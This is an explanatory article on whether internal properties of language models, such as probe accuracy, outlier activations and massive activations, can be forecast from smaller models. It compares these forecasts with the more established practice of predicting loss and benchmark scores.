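# Forecasting the internal properties of larger language models from smaller ones

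## Internal properties of language models and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers usually train models of several sizes by a similar recipe, measuring size by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. For some years they have been able to predict a large model's loss, the average error of its next-word predictions, from the losses of smaller models. It is a newer and less settled question whether they can predict a model's internal properties in the same way. Researchers measure a property in several small models, fit a trend, and use it to predict the same measurement in a larger one. The property might be the share of the model's units that are active on a typical word, or how well a simple classifier can identify false statements from the numbers the model computes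 internally.

The most practical reason to forecast a model's internal properties is that a good forecast would let a safety team plan its monitoring before the model exists. Developers screen inputs and outputs for harm with small classifiers that run on a model's internal numbers. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out that each new model needs its own classifier, and that nobody knows in advance how well it will perform or how many labelled examples it will need.

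Some researchers also hope that forecasting internal changes could give early warning of new abilities, since the mechanism behind an ability may form inside a model before the ability shows in its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting when a model might learn specific abilities among the goals of the field, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) had earlier raised the possibility of "anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models".

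### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module is made up of several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons.

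Activations are the numbers that a model computes in its layers while it processes a text. Parameters, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then "The Colosseum is in", its parameters are the same but its activations at the last word differ, so it can continue with "Paris" in the first case and "Rome" in the second.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

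vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, so layer 30 can still use a result from layer 3 unless a layer in between cancels it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream's width, the number of entries in its vector, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

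Nothing in the architecture singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the parameters to match would give a model with exactly the same behaviour, so the 57th number in the stream has no meaning of its own, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead. An MLP, however, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Counting active neurons is therefore a sensible way to measure activity inside an MLP, while counting active coordinates in the residual stream is fairly arbitrary.

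### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation vector extends along that direction. The standard example is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as would be expected if royalty and gender each had a direction.

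Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature beyond this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a feature as a unit that does not decompose into simpler independent factors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for properties that would each have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network, and warns against settling on any definition too early. A forecast of how many features a larger model will have therefore depends on which definition is used.

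Neurons in language models seem to rarely represent just one feature. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this is possible with an example in which two features share a single number. Feature A raises the number by 1 and feature B lowers it by 1, so the sign shows which one is present. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on average once in 10,000 inputs, so two rare features can share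 one dimension with few errors. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and a space that large contains a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, so features stored along them interfere only slightly.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as Shi and colleagues show with another small example. Two features lie along perpendicular directions in a space of two neurons. If both directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

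### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If features overlap, researchers need some way to pull them apart. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that they train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each entry, multiplies each direction by the value of its entry, and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. In the classic version, training minimises

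squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the absolute values of the entries

where the constant λ sets how hard the second term pushes entries towards zero. A popular alternative drops that term and simply keeps the k largest entries.

Each entry in the long list is a latent. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the dictionary is eight times as large, the SAE has 32,768 latents. Perhaps 32 of them are active on a given token, and a single latent might be active almost only on French text.

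A latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may or may not match a feature of the model. An SAE can split one feature across several latents or learn near-duplicates, and some latents may never become active. The researcher also chooses the number of latents. A count of latents therefore mainly describes the SAE, and inferring the number of features in the model from it takes further argument.

### Linear probes and AUROC

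Unlike an SAE, which finds structure without being given a property to test for, a linear probe tests for one property that the researcher has chosen beforehand. The researcher runs labelled examples, such as true and false statements, through the model and saves the activation vector from a chosen layer for each. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to these vectors, without changing the model. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds up the results. In this example, a high total means the statement is classified as false, and a low total means it is classified as true.

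*Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe's performance as a function of the classifier, the model, the model's training data and the probe's data. Anyone comparing probes across model sizes has to keep the other three factors the same, because changes in them could also produce a trend.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for detecting false statements gives three false statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true statements scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a false and a true statement (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC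 is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Wu and Wei use probe error (1 minus AUROC), which is 0.11 here. This makes trends easier to see. Raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99, but on the AUROC scale the model seems to have stopped improving in the second case.

### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a property can be read off the activations, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers, or the probe may have detected something correlated with the property, such as a word that happens to be more common in the false statements. One partial safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well there, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

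To learn whether the model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the probe's direction from the activation vector and check whether the output changes. They can also copy the part of the vector along that direction from one input to another and check whether the model's answer changes to match. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace such a test. An intervention can still miss a property that the model uses. Barez and colleagues note that if removal changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

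A low probe score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and its being linearly decodable. In the example of two features stored in one number, a decoder that can treat positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. So if a probe's score rises with model size, the larger model may have information that the smaller one lacks, or the smaller model may already have it in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly.

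A monitor only has to detect a concept, so it is enough that the concept can be read from the model's activations. A claim that a larger model will act on a concept needs evidence that the model uses it, which a forecast of probe scores does not provide.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. The best-known example uses induction heads to continue repeated patterns. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head records at each position which token came before. A later head, the induction head, uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier B, and raises the probability that C comes next.

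Researchers typically test a proposed circuit by checking whether its components alone reproduce the model's performance on examples of the task. A circuit is harder to forecast than a probe score because it is not a single number. A forecast could address whether the same algorithm will recur in a larger model, how many attention heads will take part, or which layers they will be in, and one of these may stay the same while the others change.

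### Power laws

Many of the proposed trends are power laws. A power law has the form y = A × N^b, where N is the size of the model and A and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Take A = 0.4 and b = −0.5, with N in billions of parameters:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Predicted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.05 |

Each fourfold increase in size halves the value. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, these points fall on a straight line with a slope of −0.5. Researchers can extend this line to forecast the value for a larger model.

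A small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. Suppose the value at 16 billion parameters is right but the true exponent is −0.45. The real value is then about 7% above the forecast at 64 billion parameters and about 26% above it at 1,600 billion. A rising power law must also eventually fail for any quantity with a maximum, such as the share of inactive neurons, which cannot exceed 1. Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, so a good fit to a few small models is weak evidence about a much larger one. A stronger test is to fit the line without the largest model and check how closely it predicts that model's value.

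### Three kinds of prediction

The word "forecast" covers three different problems in this literature, and success at one says little about the others.

Researchers most often predict across sizes within one family, a set of models that one developer releases together. Qwen2.5, for example, comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models in a family have broadly similar training data and architecture, so they differ mainly in size. However, their residual streams have different widths and they may have different numbers of layers, so a direction in the small model does not automatically correspond to one in the large model. Forecasts across sizes therefore usually concern summary numbers, such as a probe's error at its best layer.

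To predict across families, researchers test whether a trend in one developer's models holds for another's. The data, tokens and architectural details may all change along with size. Two families might both follow a power law but with different constants. Someone who knew only the first family would then know the shape of the second family's curve but not its height or slope, and would have to measure a few of the second family's smaller models before predicting a larger one.

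Prediction within a training run uses early checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, to predict later stages of the same model. The width and the number of layers stay fixed, and the aim is usually to predict when a change will happen. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) explains that this is difficult because loss declines smoothly during training while an ability can appear abruptly, so a useful forecast has to predict when the ability will appear. These forecasts need checkpoints from the run itself, so a safety team that wants to plan its probes before training starts has to rely on other models.

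Barez and colleagues describe work by Stella Biderman and others on predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training data. The researchers tried forecasting this in two ways, from smaller, fully trained models and from partly trained checkpoints of the target model. Both methods take computing time, so the researchers had to compare them using equal amounts of it.

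## Forecasts of loss, the standard of comparison

Developers can forecast a language model's loss more accurately than almost anything else about it, so loss forecasts are a natural standard for judging forecasts of internal properties. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers average the loss over a large text and measure it in nats. An average loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²).

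### The loss law

To make a forecast, developers first train a ladder of small models, a series of increasing size that follows a single recipe for data, architecture and training settings. They fit a formula to the final losses and then evaluate it for the model they plan to build. The most common formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla:

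L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training text. Both are power laws, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers do not agree on why loss follows such a regular curve, though some attribute it to superposition.

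Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. With these constants, a model of 500 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens should reach a loss of 1.69 + 0.45 + 0.65 = 2.79. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, should reach 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 1.96. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is roughly 6 × N × D, so the second model takes about 10,000 times as much.

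### Why a good fit can still mislead

Researchers usually find the five constants by adjusting each of a grid of initial guesses until the predicted losses are close to the observed ones, then keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that very different constants can fit a ladder equally well. For four published ladders, they searched for constants that matched the data at least as closely as those found by the usual method. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

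Those factors are so large partly because loss changes slowly with compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, cutting the compute of the 50-billion-parameter run by more than a third would raise its loss by only 1%. A small error in forecast loss can therefore mean a large error in the compute needed to reach a target loss.

If every model in the ladder trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the size term and the data term always shrink together, and the fit cannot separate their effects. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that a fixed ratio makes the constants unstable when a and b are nearly equal, as they often are. MIT News reports some researchers' advice to start with models of five sizes.

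Forecasts of loss on held-out runs are typically off by about 1% to 3%. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to 221 of the original Chinchilla runs, all with at most 4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the larger runs with an average error of 1.34% using a power law and 0.79% using a more flexible curve. *Skaling* (2026) used another collection of runs and tested predictions for high-compute models with close to the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The average error was 3.47% with the Chinchilla formula and 0.88% with a modified formula.

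### GPT-4 and the Delphi suite

The best-known early forecast of this kind was for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI reported predicting the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It used a simpler formula with compute as the only input, L(C) = a × C^b + c, fitted to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. In the published graph, GPT-4 lies very close to the predicted curve, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and compute, so outsiders could not repeat the forecast.

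Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, has since published a forecast that outsiders can check. Its Delphi suite covers training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered its forecast in advance and predicted the final loss of the largest run to within 0.2%. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens. The team fitted the forecast to 81 smaller runs, the largest of which used about 333 times less compute than the final run. Together, the 81 runs used more than 1/333 of the final run's compute.

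At each compute budget, the team trained models of several sizes, so the ratio of tokens to parameters also varied. One of these models, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, is named for its compute, parameter count and number of training tokens. It was trained on about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest Delphi model.

A ladder like this is useful only if the large run is as well tuned as the small ones. If a learning rate (the size of each training update) suits the small models but is too high for the large one, the large model's loss will be above the curve even if the formula is right. Delphi's recipe therefore calculates the learning rate from the scale of the run. One part of the rule multiplies it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference value of 2.5 billion. For the 25-billion-parameter run, this factor alone cuts the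 learning rate about fivefold. The recipe also uses an optimiser called AdamH, which keeps the overall magnitude of each weight matrix at its initial value. This removes the need for weight decay, a setting developers would otherwise have to choose again at each scale.

*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) re-analysed the suite and found that the recipe was not enough by itself. A plain fit of L(N, D) to the same 81 runs had an average error of 0.149 nats on the seven larger held-out runs, compared with 0.0182 nats for the Marin team's forecasts. The published error of 0.2% for the largest run would be only about 0.005 nats on a loss of between 2 and 3 nats, so that forecast seems to have been better than the team's average. Li and Liu corrected the plain fit with TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor for tables of data. This reduced the average error to 0.0093 nats, but the error grew from 0.005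 nats at 10^21 FLOPs to 0.032 nats at 10^23.

Marin has also forecast losses for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and the run finished with a slightly lower loss. For a later run with 535 billion parameters, Marin extrapolated from four smaller models. Li and Liu compared this forecast with 14 evaluations from the first 15% of training and found an average error of 0.0576 nats. TabPFN reduced the error to 0.0216 when they also gave it five early evaluations from the run itself. Without those evaluations, its error was 0.0788, higher than that of Marin's law, so its advantage came from the early evaluations.

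### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark accuracy is much harder to forecast than loss, even for the same model. The largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard curve to the GSM8K scores of Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, and its forecast was 13 percentage points too low. Adding models up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error by only one point. Every model below 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, so there was almost no trend to extend. Larger models in this range gave correct answers higher probabilities, but seldom high enough to produce a full correct solution.

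A common remedy is to forecast in two steps. Marin, for example, first predicts a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then converts it to accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. Errors in the two steps can add up, and the second step assumes that the curve also holds for the new model.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks: A Reality Check* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing results and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the others, it could stay flat, get worse with scale or jump suddenly. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using a different text to measure loss, could also change the trend.

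Krajewski and colleagues disputed the pessimistic conclusion later that year, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped the intermediate step and fitted accuracy directly to compute. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, in models of up to 17 billion parameters, and the direct fit extrapolated better than the two-step method. The two findings are compatible. A direct fit works only where the small models already score above chance, so it would not have helped with GSM8K on the small Delphi models.

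In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026), Hu, Lourie, Cho and two colleagues replaced fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. Like other methods that predict within a training run, it needs early results from the model it is forecasting.

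To avoid near-zero scores, Van Adrichem and colleagues make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the worked solution helps to choose each token of the answer, and a number H sets how much influence it has. With this help, even weak models score well above zero. The researchers fit accuracy as a function of compute and H, then use the fit to predict accuracy at H = 0, where there is no help. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, they predicted the largest Delphi model's score to within 3 percentage points. The result depended on averaging over training runs with different random seeds. With a single seed at each compute budget, the mean error over all the forecasts they tried rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

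### Four tests of a forecast

These cases suggest four questions to ask of any forecast across model sizes, whether it concerns loss, accuracy or an internal property.

Predicting the loss of a held-out larger model is stronger evidence than showing a good fit. The evidence is stronger still if the forecast was public before the result was known, as with Delphi, because researchers who already have the answer can try several formulas and keep the one that works.

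*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's error in proportion to the logarithm of the extrapolation ratio. This ratio can be very different for compute and for parameters. Delphi's forecast covered a 333-fold increase in compute, but the final model had less than four times as many parameters as the 6.7-billion-parameter model in the ladder.

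Judging a forecast requires knowing whether its error was smaller than that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the larger model will have the same value as the largest small one, and whether the recipe stayed fixed. The recipe often changes within the model families that companies release. Van Adrichem and colleagues used five families, of which only Delphi was explicitly a ladder with one data recipe. They could not tell how much of their error was due to the method and how much to the families.

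The table applies the four tests to some of the forecasts above. It also includes van Adrichem and colleagues' forecast for Qwen2.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition, which they made from the family's two smallest models.

| Forecast | Larger model held out | Extrapolation ratio | Error, against a simpler method | Recipe fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Yes, predicted early in the run | 10,000 in compute | No figures published | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
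| Delphi, loss | Yes, registered in advance | 333 in compute | 0.018 nats, against 0.149 (mean of seven runs) | Yes |
| Delphi, GSM8K with hints | Yes, but after the run | 1,000 in compute | Under 3 points, against 13 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5, AIME with hints | Yes, but after the run | About 21 in parameters | 3.0 points, against 88.2 | Only in part |

### Comparing errors in loss and AUROC

Delphi's 0.2% error and the error of a probe forecast, which researchers may state as a difference in AUROC, are on different scales, so the smaller number is not necessarily the better forecast. A relative error in loss is a share of the whole loss, including the constant E, which does not change with model size. In the example with a loss of 1.96, an error of 1% is about 0.02 nats. Only 0.27 nats of that loss depend on size and data, so the same error is 7% of this part.

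A small miss in forecasting AUROC can be large relative to the probe's error (1 − AUROC). Suppose the forecast is 0.975 and the larger model's probe scores 0.98. The forecast is off by only 0.005, but it implies a probe error of 0.025 instead of 0.02, which is 25% too high.

A fairer comparison is how much each forecast improves on assuming no change. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a run with 300 times less compute than the 50-billion-parameter model would have a loss of about 2.34. Assuming the same loss for the larger model would be wrong by 19%, so a forecast within 0.2% removes about 99% of that error. If the best probe on the small models scored 0.97, assuming no change would miss the larger model's 0.98 by 0.01, and the forecast of 0.975 removes only half of that error. Such a small difference could also be chance if the probe's test set has only a few hundred examples, whereas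 developers can average loss over millions of tokens.

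## Outlier activations and the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold

One of the first suggestions that an internal property could be forecast from smaller models came from work on saving memory. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they need. Existing methods worked on small models but failed on models with several billion parameters. The researchers traced the failure to a few dimensions of the models' internal vectors, where values were up to 20 times larger than in the others. They called these "outlier features". Others call them "outlier dimensions", which is clearer because each one is a single coordinate of the vector and need not represent any property of the text.

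### Why a few large values break 8-bit compression

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. The simplest way to convert activations to 8 bits is to find the largest magnitude among them, scale them all so that it becomes 127, and round to whole numbers. If the largest activation is 3.5, the values that 8 bits can represent are about 0.03 apart, and an activation of 0.2 becomes 0.19 after rounding. If the set also includes an activation of 60, the representable values are 0.47 apart and 0.2 becomes zero. A single large activation can therefore destroy much of the information in the small ones.

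Engineers can give each token's vector its own scale, so that an outlier at one token does not affect the others. This did not work for the large models, because nearly every vector contained outliers in the same few dimensions.

LLM.int8(), Dettmers and colleagues' method, separates out every dimension that contains a value of 6 or more. It multiplies those dimensions in 16-bit precision and the remaining 99.9% of values in 8-bit, then adds the results. They tested it by measuring perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 both at full precision and with LLM.int8(), compared with 19.08 with the simplest 8-bit method.

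The model's performance also depends on the outlier dimensions. When the researchers set these dimensions to zero, of which there were at most seven, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Setting seven random dimensions to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

### The jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters

To study how outliers change with model size, Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. They chose the two percentages so that their smallest model would have just one outlier dimension. They examined four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five models that Meta had trained with its fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI.

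As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions with outliers rose from 35% to 75%. The researchers called this jump a phase shift. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in only six dimensions. The outliers also became larger, and simple 8-bit methods began to fail at about the same model size.

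The paper's detailed results, some of which are below, give slightly lower figures for the 6-billion-parameter model than its main text does.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity | Layers affected | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.125 | 25.7 | 25% | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 41% | 2 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 15.9 | 64% | 4 |
| Meta | 2.7 | 14.4 | 52% | 5 |
| GPT-J | 6.0 | 13.8 | 62% | 6 |
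| Meta | 6.7 | 13.3 | 100% | 6 |
| Meta | 13 | 12.5 | 100% | 7 |

The models on either side of the jump come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. Meta's models alone also show a large rise, from 52% to 100%, somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The data therefore do not establish a threshold as precise as 6.7 billion.

### Sudden against size, smooth against perplexity

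When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same results against perplexity instead of size, the sudden jump became a curve that rose gradually and then more steeply. This is partly because of how the points are spaced. A model with 6.7 billion parameters is only 12% larger than one with 6 billion, so the two points nearly overlap on a size axis, and any difference between them looks abrupt. Their perplexities are 13.3 and 13.8, about the same gap as between the 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, and the next weaker model, at 14.4. Plotting against perplexity therefore spreads the same rise over a normal interval.

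The number of outlier dimensions also tracks perplexity more consistently than model size. Across all ten models, it never falls as perplexity improves. Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model has more outlier dimensions than the slightly larger GPT-2 model, but it also has a much lower perplexity, which depends on the amount and quality of the training data as well as size.

Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the change was not sudden. They suggested that researchers could use exponential trends in smaller models to see such a jump coming. Such a forecast would require knowing the larger model's perplexity in advance, but developers can predict that well.

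They did not test the idea by holding out a larger model, but their published figures allow a rough check. An exponential curve fitted to the eight models with perplexities of 13.8 or more predicts that outliers will affect about 60% of layers at a perplexity of 13.3, but the actual figure was 100%. Although the rise looks smooth in hindsight when plotted against perplexity, the fitted curve would have predicted it no better than assuming no change from GPT-J, which gives 62%.

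A similar dispute concerns sudden gains in what models can do. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review evidence that continuous measures smooth out some, but not all, jumps in benchmark scores. They also report that training loss can predict abilities, though this relationship can fail when the test data differ from the training data.

### The same size without the outliers

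Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, asked whether 8-bit compression failed because of the models' size or because of how developers had trained them. The team, mostly at the company Cohere, trained models with the same architecture from scratch and varied four training choices. They began with 410 million parameters, where compression did almost no harm whatever the training choices, and then moved to 6 billion. Most comparisons used models from early in training.

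The choices were:

- Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. They tried strengths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.
- Gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the parameters. They trained with and without it.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. They tried rates of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.
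- The 16-bit number format used in training. They compared fp16 with bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes.

The table gives the average change in accuracy on eight tasks from compressing each 6-billion-parameter model to 8 bits. The small gains are probably due to chance.

| Training choice | Better setting | Worse setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without clipping | 0.1: −0.09% | 0.001: −1.36% |
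| Gradient clipping, with weight decay of 0.001 | Clipping: +0.41% | None: −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0: +0.32% | 0.8: −0.57% |
| Number format, with weight decay of 0.01 | bf16: +0.77% | fp16: −1.73% |

The team then combined the better settings and used them to fully train models with up to 52 billion parameters. Compression barely changed the largest model's average score, which went from 77.31 to 77.39. By contrast, OPT-66B, a Meta model of similar size, lost about 42% of its accuracy on a smaller set of tasks.

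This shows that the failure is avoidable, but it does not fully explain why OPT failed. Even with the worst recipe that Ahmadian and colleagues tried, compression reduced performance by less than 2%, compared with 42% for OPT. Some of the gap may come from longer training, since the damage from compression grew as training went on, and some from differences in data or architecture that the team did not test.

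The evidence on outliers is also less clear than the evidence on compression. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants or the fully trained models had outlier dimensions by Dettmers and colleagues' definition. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 6 to 4.2, the variant with fp16 and weak weight decay had six outlier dimensions, while the other 6-billion-parameter models still had none. Compression also damaged that variant most. But when they defined an outlier relative to the other values in the same vector, the counts no longer clearly tracked the damage. A forecast of the number of outliers can therefore depend heavily on the cut-off.

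Dettmers and colleagues found a trend that held for Meta's models, including the OPT family, in which simple 8-bit compression also failed from 6.7 billion parameters upward. The trend did not extend to all large models. Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model had no outliers by the same definition, although the trend would have predicted them in every layer.

### What produces the outliers

Outliers line up with single coordinates of the residual stream, which is odd because the architecture gives these coordinates no special role. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes earlier work that attributes this alignment to Adam, the most widely used type of optimiser. Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, which gives individual coordinates a special status during training.

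Experiments that change the optimiser or the architecture support this view. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that removing the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors before each module, greatly reduced outliers. Their redesigned model had the same perplexity as a standard one at 1.2 billion parameters. Using an optimiser that does not treat each coordinate separately also reduced outliers.

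In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. To prevent outliers, they used an optimiser called Muon, a simpler normalisation layer and an extra transformation of the token vectors. Their measure of outliers was excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and grows as extreme values become more dominant. It was 0.04 in their model and 1,818.56 in a standard one. The changes added a training overhead of only 2%.

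Not every design change has this effect. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for composing their output, to test whether the outliers arose because the residual stream served too many functions. The outliers reappeared inside the new channel.

### Massive activations in current models

Recent research is mostly about massive activations, which are related to outlier dimensions but distinct from them. An outlier dimension has large values at many token positions. A massive activation is a single enormous value, usually at the first token or a punctuation mark, that hardly changes from one text to another. By a common definition, its magnitude is over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its vector. Massive activations are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens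 with little content that an attention head attends to when no other token is useful.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through models from eight recent families. Of the 24 models in their main analysis, 20 had massive activations. The largest activation usually grew with size within a family, but differences between families were far greater. These are the peaks for models with roughly 30 billion parameters:

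| Model | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 |
| Qwen3 32B | 35,328 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30,848 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | about 1,850 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 132 |

In these measurements, a size trend fitted to one model family predicted a larger model in that family much better than it predicted models in other families. In Qwen2.5, the peak was 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters and 13,248 at 7 billion. A power law through those two points predicts about 21,900 at 32 billion, which is 29% too low but has about half the error of assuming no change from 7 billion. The same power law predicts about 20,700 at 27 billion parameters, which is 11 times too high for Qwen3.5 and 34 times too low for Gemma 3. The trend can also reverse within a family. Chen and colleagues found a lower peak in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2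 model than in the 2-billion-parameter one.

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, made a more deliberate attempt at prediction with Pythia, a family of nine models that EleutherAI trained for research. They measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median. At the end of training, it was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. The ratio grows more slowly at larger sizes, so a power law through the first two values would predict about 11,200 for the largest model, 3.5 times the measured ratio.

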